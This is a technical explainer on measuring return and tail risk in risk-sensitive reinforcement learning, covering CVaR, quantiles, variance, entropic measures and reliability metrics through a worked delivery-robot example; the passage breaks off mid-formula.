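# How to evaluate risk-sensitive learning agents on return and tail risk together

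## Return, cost and the worst outcomes: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest average reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning also considers how bad the worst outcomes are, and trains agents to give up some average reward in exchange for fewer or milder disasters. It is hard to tell whether a particular agent has made that exchange, and how much reward it gave up, because disasters are so rare that most test runs contain none, and because an agent can avoid them all by doing nothing useful.

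### How an agent learns, and why its results vary

At each step, a learning agent such as a delivery robot observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An episode is one complete run from start to end, and the return is the total reward over that run. Training repeats this loop of observation, action and reward many times and adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high returns become more likely. The standard mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward rule, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

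(Most training algorithms also discount, meaning that later rewards count for a little less. Evaluations often drop the discount. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, train with discounted targets but score complete episodes on their plain totals.)

A fixed policy usually produces a different return each time it is run. Luo (2024), in *Policy Learning under Uncertainty and Risk*, attributes this to randomness in rewards, state transitions and the policy itself, since many policies sample their actions from a probability distribution. The starting state also varies. In the navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming use, every reset draws a new layout. A single fixed policy therefore has a distribution of returns. Learning adds further spread because each update changes the policy and with it the returns. *Moments Matter* (2026) treats this spread as a separate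 distribution.

The expected return is the mean of the return distribution, which is the average return over infinitely many episodes. A risk-neutral agent maximises only this mean. This works well where chance plays little part, as in Atari games and Go, the tasks that Luo points out first made reinforcement learning famous.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses a small maze in which the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching the goal. The shortest route crosses a red square whose reward is random, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 30. On average the red square is no worse than any other, so the best risk-neutral policy crosses it. An agent trained to improve its worst tenth of episodes should take a longer route around it, so the right route depends on the agent's objective.

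### A bad tail of return, or a separate cost

There are two ways to tell the robot that falling down the stairs is bad.

A designer can include the fall in the reward. If a quick delivery earns 20 points and a fall loses 100, a run with both has a return of −80, and the danger shows up as a low tail in the distribution of returns.

Alternatively, the designer can use the reward only for the task and record harm in a second number, the cost. In the robot-navigation example of *ActSafe* (2024), the reward is the negative distance to the target, and each collision with an obstacle adds a cost of 1. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) has costs for touching hazards, exceeding a speed limit, rising above a set height, letting a restricted limb touch the ground and leaving the permitted area. Some of these costs depend only on whether a violation occurs at each step, while others grow with the size of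 the violation.

Adding a cost and a limit to a Markov decision process gives a constrained Markov decision process. The episodic cost C is the sum of the costs over one episode, the budget d is the limit on it, and the standard problem is to

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where R is the return and E stands for the mean over episodes. In the tasks that Tetteh and Fleming use, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and the budget is 25. For a simulated runner that incurs a cost of 1 at every step above its speed limit, this allows 25 speeding steps per episode, on average.

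Folding harm into the reward requires an exchange rate, such as how many lost deliveries are as bad as one fall. A budget avoids the exchange rate but requires someone to decide how much harm is tolerable. It also does not penalise harm below the limit, so a policy gets no reward for reducing its mean cost from 24 to 2 if both are within the limit.

*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) likewise divides the research literature into methods that put risk into the objective and methods that put it into constraints. These categories can overlap, because a designer can constrain the tail of the cost instead of its mean, a hybrid that *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes.

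### Quantiles and CVaR

The risk level, alpha (α), sets how much of the distribution counts as the tail. At α = 0.1, the tail is the worst 10% of episodes.

The α-quantile of return separates the worst α fraction of episodes from the rest. In finance it is called value at risk, or VaR. It marks where the tail begins, but not how far down the tail goes. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome within the tail, so it does reflect how bad those outcomes are. This name also comes from finance, where *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) showed how to minimise CVaR for portfolios.

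Write q(u) for the u-quantile of whatever quantity is at issue. For returns, where low is bad, CVaR averages the quantiles at the bottom:

CVaR of return = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α.

For costs, where high is bad, it averages the quantiles at the top:

CVaR of cost = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

A good policy therefore has a high CVaR of return and a low CVaR of cost. In the original papers, Rockafellar and Uryasev work with losses and give the confidence level instead of the tail fraction, so their 0.90 is α = 0.1 here.

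The CVaR of cost is simple to calculate from a finite set of test episodes. Tetteh and Fleming run each policy for 100 episodes, sort the episodes by cost and average the ten with the highest cost. They show why this is useful with an example policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but its CVaR at 0.1 is 100, four times the budget. They call a policy tail-safe when its cost CVaR is within the budget, so this policy is not tail-safe. This standard is stricter than meeting the budget on average, though it still allows single episodes to exceed the budget.

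### Four policies

Four invented policies for the delivery robot will serve as a running example.

| Policy | Return | Mean | Quantile at 0.1 | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 with probability 0.96, −80 with probability 0.04 | 16 | 20 | −20 |
| B | always 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| C | always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 12 with probability 0.96, 112 with probability 0.04 | 16 | 12 | 12 |

Policy A takes the shortcut past the stairs and falls one time in 25. Policy B takes the long way round. Policy C stays on its charger. Policy D also takes the long way, and one time in 25 it finds a bonus worth 100 points.

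The CVaR of A takes some care. Line up its episodes from worst to best and take the bottom 10%. The falls fill only 4% of the line. The remaining 6% has to come from the next-worst episodes, which are ordinary successful deliveries. So the tail holds 0.04 of probability at −80 and 0.06 at +20:

- the falls contribute 0.04 × (−80) = −3.2;
- the deliveries contribute 0.06 × 20 = 1.2;
- the sum is −2.0, and dividing by the size of the tail, 0.1, gives −20.

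When the probability of a single outcome straddles the edge of the tail, CVaR should count only the part that falls inside the tail, as Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) explain in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*. The 6% of deliveries above is such a part. Many texts describe CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or beyond the quantile, which is correct when returns vary smoothly but not for A. The 0.1-quantile of A is 20 and every episode of A returns 20 or less, so this method averages the entire distribution and gives the plain mean, 16. Averaging only the outcomes strictly below the quantile gives −80, which is too low.

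A second formula, which Luo and Delage take from Rockafellar and Uryasev's work, gives a check without any splitting. CVaR is the largest value of y − (1/α) × E[max(y − R, 0)] over all y. For policy A, the best y is 20. The return falls short of 20 by 100 with probability 0.04, so the average shortfall is 4 and CVaR is 20 − 4/0.1 = −20. The best y is always the quantile, and several training methods rely on this.

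For any risk level α of 0.04 or higher, the same calculation gives A a CVaR of 20 − 4/α. At α = 0.2 that is 0, the same as for the robot that never leaves its charger. At α = 0.5 it is 12, the same as for B. At α = 1 the tail is the whole distribution, so the CVaR is the mean, 16. Whether A or B has the better tail therefore depends on how much of the distribution counts as the tail, so a CVaR means very little without its risk level.

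A has the best 10% quantile of the four because its falls are too rare to affect it. Even if each fall were a hundred times worse, at −8,000 instead of −80, A's quantile would still be 20.

Policies C and D expose bad scoring rules. C has a better tail than A but is worthless. In practice, a policy can reduce its cost by ceasing to do the task, which is why Tetteh and Fleming insist on reporting return alongside tail cost. D has the same mean and spread as A, but its unusual outcomes are all good, so a measure that penalizes spread itself, such as variance, will penalize D for good outcomes.

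### The agents under test

Most risk-sensitive agents belong to one of four families, and these differ in what they put in place of the expected return.

CVaR policy gradients are the most direct approach. A policy-gradient method runs a batch of episodes and adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that seems to raise the objective. The CVaR version uses only the worst α fraction of the batch and weights each episode by how far its return fell below the quantile. This wastes data. With the batches of 20 episodes that Luo and Delage use, α = 0.1 leaves two episodes to learn from. They also describe a worse problem. If the worst episodes all have the same return, none falls below the quantile, so the weights are all zero and learning stops. The plain method failed this way in their maze. Their own variant, which adds a quantile term that uses every episode, quickly settled on the long,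 safe route.

Distributional methods estimate the whole distribution of future returns from each state and action, usually as a list of quantiles, where ordinary methods estimate only the average. The agent can then pick actions by the mean or by the tail. However, the tail of a whole episode's return also depends on what the agent has already earned, so a robot that has gained 15 points may need to choose differently from one that has just lost 50. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) handles this by adding a running tally of past rewards, called stock, to the state. With both state and stock, the agent has enough information to maximise CVaR, among other objectives.

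Exponential-utility methods are the oldest family, dating from Howard and Matheson (1972). They pass the return through an exponential curve before averaging, which for a risk-averse agent makes large losses weigh far more than large gains. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori et al., 2026) controls the curve with one parameter, β. Negative values make the agent risk-averse, positive values make it risk-seeking, and zero gives the ordinary expected return. The mathematics is convenient, but β is hard to interpret. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) argues that β does not correspond directly to the variance of return, and that the values involved can grow exponentially and cause numerical trouble even in moderately sized problems.

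Cost-constrained methods set a budget for cost. The usual technique, the Lagrangian, gives cost a weight λ and has the agent maximise E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), where d is the budget. Training raises λ while the estimated mean cost is over budget and lowers it when the mean is under. Tetteh and Fleming point out that this method uses only the mean, so it treats two policies with equal mean cost identically, however different their worst episodes are. They add that with neural networks, the method does not guarantee that even the mean cost stays within budget. Other versions constrain the tail by requiring the CVaR of cost to stay below a threshold, as in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026).

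### What an evaluation has to find out

Each family optimises something different, and an agent's score on its own training objective does not show whether it beats a risk-neutral baseline. That comparison requires measuring how much the agent improves tail outcomes, how much mean return it loses, and how uncertain both estimates are.

When the true probabilities are known, the first two parts can be calculated by subtraction. Switching from A, the risk-neutral choice among A, B and C, to B raises CVaR at 0.1 by 32 points and lowers the mean by 4. Many people would accept that trade. Switching from A to C raises CVaR by 20 points and lowers the mean by 16, and no deliveries arrive. If D is available, CVaR can be improved without lowering the mean, since D matches A's mean and B's CVaR.

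In practice, the probabilities are unknown, and an evaluator has to estimate them from test episodes. Suppose the evaluator runs policy A 20 times. The chance of seeing no falls is 0.96 to the power of 20, or about 44%. If no fall occurs, every recorded return is 20, so the estimated mean and CVaR are both 20, and A appears to beat B on both measures.

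## What each measure of downside risk captures

An evaluator who knew the exact probabilities of the four delivery robots' returns would have no sampling error, but would still have to choose a measure of downside risk. The common measures disagree, even on whether robot A, which falls down the stairs one time in 25, is riskier than robot B, which always earns a return of 12.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
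|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 384 | 0 | 0 | 384 |
| Semivariance | 368.6 | 0 | 0 | 15.4 |
| Quantile at 0.05 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | −20 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Entropic, β = −0.01 | 13.4 | 12 | 0 | 14.6 |
| Entropic, β = −0.05 | −18.6 | 12 | 0 | 12.8 |
| Probability of a return below 0 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Worst possible return | −80 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

### Variance and other measures of spread

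Variance is the average squared distance of the return R from its mean μ, E[(R − μ)²]. For A it is 0.96 × 4² + 0.04 × 96² = 384. D has the same variance because squaring removes the sign of each deviation.

Comparisons usually penalize variance with a score such as E[R] − λ × variance. For any λ above about 0.0104, this score ranks B above D, although D never returns less than B. For λ above about 0.042, it also ranks C, the robot that stays on its charger, above D. The effect of a given λ also depends on the units of reward, because multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 and the variance by 100.

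Variance does limit the probability of a return far below the mean. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) bases a training method on Cantelli's inequality, which limits the probability of a return t or more below the mean to σ²/(σ² + t²), where σ² is the variance. A fall leaves A 96 points below its mean, so the limit is 384/(384 + 9,216) = 4%, exactly the true rate. The limit for D is also 4%, but its true rate is zero. No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be lower for D, because it must also hold for A, which has the same mean and variance.

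Semivariance keeps only the part of the variance that comes from returns below the mean: E[(R − μ)² × 1{R ≤ μ}], where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This separates A from D, but D still scores 15.4 because its rare bonus lifts its mean to 16, so its ordinary 12-point deliveries count as shortfalls. Measuring shortfalls from a fixed target of 12 avoids this, giving 0 for D and 338.6 for A.

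There are many other ways to measure spread, and *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares nine of them. Here are their values for A and D, where R* is the return of a second, independent episode.

| Measure of spread | Definition | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | E[(R − μ)²] | 384 | 384 |
| Standard deviation | square root of variance | 19.6 | 19.6 |
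| Gini deviation | half of E\|R − R*\| | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Mean deviation | E\|R − μ\| | 7.68 | 7.68 |
| Mean-median deviation | E\|R − median\| | 4 | 4 |
| Inter-quantile range | 0.95-quantile minus 0.05-quantile | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR deviation | μ minus CVaR at 0.1 | 36 | 4 |
| Semivariance | as above | 368.6 | 15.4 |
| Semi-standard deviation | square root of semivariance | 19.2 | 3.9 |

Only the three one-sided measures distinguish the robots. All nine measures are zero for both B and C, so none is very informative without the average return.

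Luo and colleagues used the nine measures as training penalties. Their agents maximised the mean return minus λ times the spread, in four tasks where a risk-averse agent should avoid one region with a noisy reward. In a maze, variance and semivariance made learning unstable because the squared terms let a few extreme episodes dominate each update. Agents trained with the other seven measures all found the long, safe route. Agents trained with the inter-quantile range learned slowly when the researchers put the outliers beyond its two cut-offs. The inter-quantile range gives 0 for A for the same reason.

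In a harder task, agents had to land a simulated spacecraft, with noise added to the reward for landing on the right. Agents trained with CVaR deviation, Gini deviation, mean deviation or semi-standard deviation landed on the left more than 80% of the time. With standard deviation or mean-median deviation, that rate stayed below 60%. Across all four tasks, CVaR deviation and Gini deviation were the most reliable.

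Gini deviation cannot separate A from D, but the noise in the three larger tasks explains why it still succeeded. That noise was Gaussian with mean zero, so good and bad surprises were equally common, and avoiding one meant avoiding the other. The experiments are good evidence about which penalties train well, but much weaker evidence about which ones capture downside risk, because the larger tasks contained nothing like D's bonus.

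### Quantiles, failure rates and the worst episode

The α-quantile is the smallest return x for which the chance of getting x or less is at least α. A falls in only 4% of episodes, so the falls don't affect its quantile at α = 0.05 or 0.1, and its quantile of 20 beats B's 12. If a slightly more slippery floor raised that rate to 6%, A's 0.05-quantile would drop by 100 points. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, say the problem is that risk managers ask for the smallest loss in the tail, when it would be more natural to ask for the expected loss there.

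The probability of failure is P(R < r), where r is the threshold below which a return counts as failure. With r = 0, A fails 4% of the time and the others never do. With r = 10, C fails every time, which is reasonable for a delivery robot that delivers nothing. Tangri and Calliess note that requiring episodic cost to exceed the budget in at most a fraction ε of episodes is the same as requiring the (1 − ε)-quantile of cost to stay within the budget. Like the quantile, a failure rate ignores severity, so a fall costing 100 points counts the same as one costing 10,000. This loses nothing when all failures are alike, as when a component either breaks or doesn't, and a failure rate is the easiest of these measures to explain. When failures differ in severity, a limit on the CVaR of cost is stricter. Any policy that meets the CVaR limit at ε also meets the limit on the failure rate, but the reverse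 is not true.

The worst observed outcome requires no α or threshold, but it depends heavily on the number of episodes run, not only on the policy. The chance that A's worst return is −80 is 56% in 20 episodes and 98% in 100. Because more episodes tend to lower the worst return, this measure can only compare agents that ran the same number of episodes. It also doesn't measure how often the worst outcome occurs, so a robot that fell in half its episodes would have the same worst return as A.

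### The entropic certainty equivalent

The exponential-utility methods have a matching measure, (1/β) × log E[exp(βR)]. When β is negative, this is the guaranteed return that a risk-averse agent with exponential utility would accept in exchange for the random return R.

For A at β = −0.05, an ordinary delivery enters the average as exp(−1), about 0.37, and a fall as exp(4), about 54.6. The 4% of episodes with falls therefore account for 2.18 of the average of 2.54. This gives A a value of −18.6, far below B's 12. At β = −0.01, falls have much less weight and A scores higher than B, at 13.4. The ranking switches at β ≈ −0.0135.

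For β close to zero, Jonnalagadda and colleagues give the approximation E[R] + (β/2) × variance. At β = −0.01, this is 14.1 for both A and D. The exact values are 13.4 for A and 14.6 for D, because the full formula also accounts for whether the unusual outcomes lie above or below the mean. At β = −0.05, the approximation gives 6.4 for both robots, which is about 25 points too high for A. This supports their criticism that mean-variance scores only describe an agent with almost no risk aversion.

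The entropic measure uses every episode, so unlike CVaR at 0.1 it gives D some credit for its bonus. Its weakness is that it depends on the units of reward, so a published β can't be interpreted without the reward scale. If the designers multiply every reward by five, A returns 100 or −400 and B returns 60. At β = −0.01, A now scores about −93, far below B, although the robots behave as before.

### Coherence

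In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four axioms that any reasonable measure of financial risk should satisfy, and called a measure coherent if it satisfies them all. In these axioms a higher number means more risk, so here the risk of a policy is minus its CVaR, or minus its quantile.

- **Monotonicity.** If one policy does at least as well as another whatever happens, its risk is no higher. Scores that subtract a multiple of the variance break this rule when they rank B above D.
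- **Translation invariance.** Adding a guaranteed 5 points to every episode lowers the risk by exactly 5. This puts risk in the same units as reward.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling every reward doubles the risk. The entropic measure fails here.
- **Subadditivity.** The risk of two things together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR satisfies all four. The quantile fails subadditivity, as two copies of robot A show. Each has a 0.05-quantile of 20 and therefore a risk of −20, so subadditivity requires the pair's risk to be −40 or less. But if the robots fall independently, the chance that at least one falls is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%. That is more than 5%, so the 0.05-quantile of their total return is −60 and the risk is +60. *Value at Risk Expected Shortfall and Marginal Risk Contribution* gives a similar example with loans. One loan with a default chance below 1% has a value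 at risk of zero at the 1% level, but a large pool of such loans almost certainly contains some defaults.

The CVaR of a combined risk is better than the sum of the separate CVaRs only when combining them spreads the risk. Each robot has a CVaR of −60 at the 0.05 level. The independent pair has a CVaR of −63.2, far better than the sum of −120. If a power cut always made both robots fall at the same moment, the pair's CVaR would be exactly −120.

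Acerbi and Tasche argued that a measure without these properties should not be called a risk measure, and compared using one to reading the temperature off a barometer. Bank regulation has since moved toward measures with these properties, and Wang and Zitikis (2020) conclude from this change that CVaR is now the most important risk measure in banking practice.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue for an axiomatic approach for robots too, and show that the measures which satisfy their axioms are the distortion risk metrics. For a cost that is never negative, such a metric replaces the chance s of exceeding each cost level with an adjusted chance g(s), and then averages as usual. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, note that a distortion metric is coherent exactly when g is concave, meaning that it bends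 downwards. For CVaR, g(s) is s/α capped at 1, which is concave, but for the quantile, g jumps from 0 to 1 at α, which is not.

Subadditivity clearly matters to someone who runs a fleet and approves each robot separately. For a single robot the quantile's failure to register severity seems the more serious fault. Positive homogeneity is open to dispute as well, since a loss of 8,000 points may well be more than a hundred times as bad as a loss of 80. The entropic measure treats it that way, and someone with those preferences has no reason to count its incoherence as a defect. (Measures of spread can never be coherent in this sense, because a guaranteed 5 points leaves the spread unchanged.)

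### CVaR as a mean under pessimistic probabilities

CVaR at level α is also the lowest mean return an opponent could force by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, if the opponent can multiply each probability by at most 1/α.

For A at α = 0.1, the opponent may multiply the chance of a fall by 10, from 4% to 40%. Deliveries then succeed 60% of the time, and the mean return is 0.4 × (−80) + 0.6 × 20 = −20, which equals the CVaR calculated earlier. At α = 0.04 the permitted factor is 25, so the opponent can make a fall certain and the mean drops to −80.

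This is useful to an evaluator who doubts the test environment. If falls happen in 4% of simulated runs but could be up to ten times as common in a real building, the worst-case mean return is −20. The protection is limited, however, because the opponent can make known outcomes more likely but cannot add new ones. For example, B's CVaR is 12 at every α, even if a real building has a hazard on the long route that the simulator left out.

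The entropic measure can be read similarly, except that the opponent faces a penalty that grows as it moves further from the true probabilities, with no fixed cap on how far it can go. The opponent does best by raising A's chance of a fall from 4% to about 10% at β = −0.01, and to 86% at β = −0.05. Numbers like these are probably the easiest way to explain to a client what a given β implies.

### Checking a forecast of CVaR

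A common technical objection to CVaR concerns how forecasts are scored. Suppose a robot predicts a statistic of its return before each delivery, and every delivery is in a different building. Each prediction can then be checked against only one outcome, so an evaluator can't average the worst ten of a hundred repeats. The evaluator instead needs a rule that scores one prediction against one outcome and, on average, gives the best score to the honest prediction. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if such a rule exists.

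Squared error works as a scoring rule for the mean. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) gives the rule (1{x ≤ v} − α)(v − x) for the quantile, where v is the forecast, x is the outcome and lower scores are better. At α = 0.1, the score is 0.9 times the gap between the two when the return is below the forecast and 0.1 times the gap when it is above. No scoring rule works for CVaR, as Gneiting (2009) pointed out in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*.

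The reason, which Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, also discuss, takes only a few lines with the robots. At α = 0.2, A and C both have a CVaR of 0. If a scoring rule for CVaR existed, a forecast of 0 would get the best average score for A and also for C. Now let a coin decide before each delivery which of the two policies runs. The average score is half of one plus half of the other, so 0 must still be the best forecast. But the mixture returns −80 with probability 0.02 and 0 with probability 0.5, and its CVaR is −8. No rule can satisfy both requirements. (Variance fails the same test, since B and C each have zero variance and a coin flip between them has a variance of 36.)

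*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* concluded that this approach could not check CVaR forecasts. A year later Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, found a way round. CVaR has no scoring rule of its own, but the quantile and CVaR together do. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a family of such rules. With v as the forecast quantile and c as the forecast CVaR, one of them is

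(1{x ≤ v} − α)(v − x) + exp(c) × [c − 1 − v + (1/α) × max(v − x, 0)].

The first part is the quantile rule again. When the rest is averaged over outcomes, the bracket becomes c − 1 − M, where M is v − (1/α) × E[max(v − R, 0)]. The best choice of c is M, which gives a score of −exp(M), so the forecaster wants M to be as large as possible. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the maximum is the CVaR, and the forecaster reaches it by setting v to the quantile. With a wrong quantile, the best c falls below the CVaR, which is why the two forecasts have to come as a pair.

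Anyone comparing two systems' CVaR forecasts must also collect their quantile forecasts, as *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) explains. Scoring CVaR forecasts with some other convenient error is risky because, as Ziegel (2013) warns in *Coherence and elicitability*, a rule that doesn't fit the quantity can give grossly misleading results. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) checks CVaR forecasts indirectly by testing quantile forecasts at several levels at once, on the grounds that CVaR is roughly their average.

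This matters for agents that predict their own risk, as distributional methods do in every state, but not when the evaluator runs a finished policy many times and computes its CVaR.

Fissler and colleagues also show why comparing forecasts can be better than testing whether one forecast is correct. They simulated returns whose mean shifted every day. An informed forecaster knew each day's mean, and an uninformed one used the same overall distribution every day. In 10,000 trials of 250 days each, the standard tests of correctness tended to accept the uninformed forecaster, which was right on average. The comparative test found its forecasts worse when the informed forecaster was the benchmark. A robot that used one overall tail estimate for every delivery could presumably pass the standard tests in the same way.

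### Choosing the risk level

Banks do not choose their own α. The Bank for International Settlements test that Fissler and colleagues use sets it at 0.01 for the quantile. Reinforcement learning has no such authority, so researchers usually choose α themselves, and 0.1 is a popular value. I suspect this is largely for convenience, because estimates get harder as α shrinks. With 100 episodes, an α of 0.1 still leaves ten in the tail.

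Huang and colleagues show that if an estimate of the return distribution is off by at most ε at every point, the CVaR is off by at most ε times the range of returns, divided by α. A's returns span 100 points, so an error of 0.01 in the distribution can change its mean by up to 1 point, its CVaR at 0.1 by up to 10 points, and its CVaR at 0.01 by up to 100. There is no such bound on the error in the quantile.

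A CVaR level that is easy to estimate may still be the wrong one to report. Take a fifth robot that returns 20 in 249 episodes out of 250 and −980 in the other, when it knocks someone down the stairs. Its mean is 16, the same as A's, and the two robots have identical CVaRs at every α from 0.04 upwards, including −20 at α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, CVaR is −80 for A and −380 for the fifth robot. An evaluation that reported CVaR at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 would look thorough but miss this difference. The entropic measure at β = −0.01 would reveal it, at about −429 for the fifth robot and 13.4 for A.

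The people who would bear the harm are better placed to choose α than the people who built the agent. They should choose it before anyone sees the results, because which agent scores better can depend on α. The choice is easier when α is expressed as a count. For a robot that makes 50 deliveries a day, α = 0.1 covers the five worst deliveries of an average day, while α = 0.001 covers the worst delivery in 20 days. If the main worry is one serious accident a month, CVaR at α = 0.1 is a poor measure because it mostly reflects late deliveries.

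When people can't agree on a level, it is better to show the whole quantile curve, which plots the return at every fraction from 0 to 1. A's curve is at −80 up to 4% and at 20 from there on, while B's is flat at 12. The plot shows that the curves cross at 4% and how much better each robot does on its side of the crossing. If one curve is never below another, the choice is easy, a case known as stochastic dominance. The method of Huang and colleagues similarly estimates the full distribution once, then uses it to calculate the mean, the variance and CVaR at any level, with error guarantees that hold for all of them together. A pass-or-fail limit or a training objective still needs a single number, but publishing the curve alongside it lets readers compare the robots at a different α.

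## Variation across episodes, tasks, training runs and training time

Computing a CVaR requires choosing both a risk level and a population. For a delivery robot, the worst tenth could be the worst tenth of one trained robot's deliveries, of the buildings it serves, of the robots that a method produces from different random seeds, or of the weeks it spends learning. Researchers call all of these tail risk, but an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

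### A grid of reliability measures

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed separate measures of the spread and tail risk of performance for each source of variation. Performance here means an agent's typical return at one evaluation.

| What varies | Spread | Tail risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time, within one training run | Interquartile range of the changes in performance between checks | CVaR of those changes (short-term) and CVaR of drawdown (long-term) |
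| Training runs | Interquartile range across runs | CVaR of the runs' final performance |
| Episodes of a fixed policy | Interquartile range of the returns | CVaR of the returns |

The interquartile range is the 75th percentile minus the 25th, so it excludes both tails by design. The measures of spread over time use changes in performance rather than raw performance, so that steady improvement during training isn't counted as instability.

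Drawdown is current performance minus the highest performance so far. Suppose a robot averages 5, 12, 9, 6 and 14 points at five successive checks. Its score never drops by more than 3 points between checks, but its drawdown at the fourth check is 6 − 12 = −6. Checking more often tends to reveal higher peaks, so Chan and colleagues advise comparing drawdowns only between experiments with the same checking schedule.

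To compare methods across tasks, they divide each measure by some measure of the method's performance, rank the methods within each task, and average the ranks. This makes tasks with different reward scales comparable, but it discards the size of the differences between methods. For finished policies, the divisor is the median performance, which fails for a policy like C, the robot that stays on its charger, because its median is 0.

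They then use a permutation test to check whether a difference in average rank could be due to chance. For two methods with 30 training runs each, the test pools the 60 runs, randomly splits them into two groups of 30, recomputes the difference in rank, and repeats this thousands of times. If the methods were equivalent, the labels on the runs would be arbitrary, and the real difference would look like the shuffled ones. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. The test doesn't assume a particular distribution shape, so it suits tail measures, but it needs enough runs. With three runs per method on a single task, there are only 20 ways to split them, so a two-sided p-value can't go below 10%.

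The researchers applied the grid to five methods on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per method and task and 30 episodes for each finished policy. Two methods, SAC and TD3, had the best median performance during training, but both did relatively poorly on reliability once training was over. SAC also beat TD3 on every reliability measure during training, although their medians were similar. On 60 Atari games, a method called Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, a distributional method, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. (The Atari data had only five training runs per game, so the CVaR across runs at any risk level up to 0.2 is simply the worst run.)

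### Later uses of the grid

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, used several of these measures to compare reward functions for agents that defend a simulated computer network. They trained 25 agents with each reward function and tested every agent for 1,000 episodes. Because the reward functions differ, they scored all agents on the number of compromised machines at each step, where lower is better. Sparse rewards respond only to a few events, such as the network being free of intrusions. The standard dense reward adds up many penalties at every step. These are their results in MiniCAGE, a simulated company network with 13 machines:

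| Reward function | Average score | Average in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, positive only | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse, positive and negative | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Sparse, negative only | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Standard dense reward | 1.41 | 2.02 |

Bates and colleagues conclude that well-chosen sparse rewards produce both better and lower-risk agents. This holds by a wide margin in the simpler of their two simulators. In the other, MiniCAGE, the sparse positive reward has the best average, but the standard reward has by far the best tail.

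It is also unclear whether the worst 5% refers to episodes or training runs. Their text describes a CVaR across episodes of a fixed policy, but their formula applies CVaR to one average per training run. If the 5% refers to episodes, the tail holds 50 of an agent's 1,000 episodes, and a score of 3.11 means that a typical agent sometimes has very bad episodes. If it refers to training runs, the tail holds little more than one of the 25 agents, and the same score means that one or two agents are bad throughout. An operator could find and discard those agents before deployment.

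Their measure of spread across runs has a different weakness, because it divides each run's result by a standard deviation before taking the interquartile range. If that standard deviation comes from the same runs, as the formula suggests, doubling the spread leaves the measure unchanged. A single disastrous run could even lower the measured spread by increasing the standard deviation.

Combining the measures into one score can also hide errors. *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues, 2025) ranks eight agents for controlling a simulated epidemic by adding up their ranks on spread, short-term risk, drawdown and median performance. In both tabulated experiments, the ranking by short-term risk is the exact reverse of the ranking by spread, so the two ranks add up to 9 for every agent and together have no effect on the overall ranking. The agents with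 the steadiest training are very unlikely to have the worst sudden drops, in perfect order, in both experiments. Someone probably sorted the short-term risk scores in the wrong direction, which is easy to do when drops are negative numbers. A plot of one measure against the other would have made the reversal obvious.

*Neetyabhas* (2026), a related policy simulation, found that rewards varied more during training for agents designed to account for uncertainty than for the plain versions of the same methods. It attributes this to the uncertainty itself. If that is right, variation in rewards during training is poor evidence of how cautious the finished policy is.

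### Pooled and per-run CVaR

Suppose half of a method's training runs produce a policy that always returns 10, and the other half produce one that always returns −10. Each run's CVaR then equals its return, so the average of the per-run CVaRs is 0. But if an evaluator pools all the episodes, the worst tenth come entirely from the bad runs, and the pooled CVaR is −10.

The pooled CVaR can never be better than the average of the per-run CVaRs. This follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For training run i, write

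G_i(y) = y − (1/α) × E_i[max(y − R, 0)],

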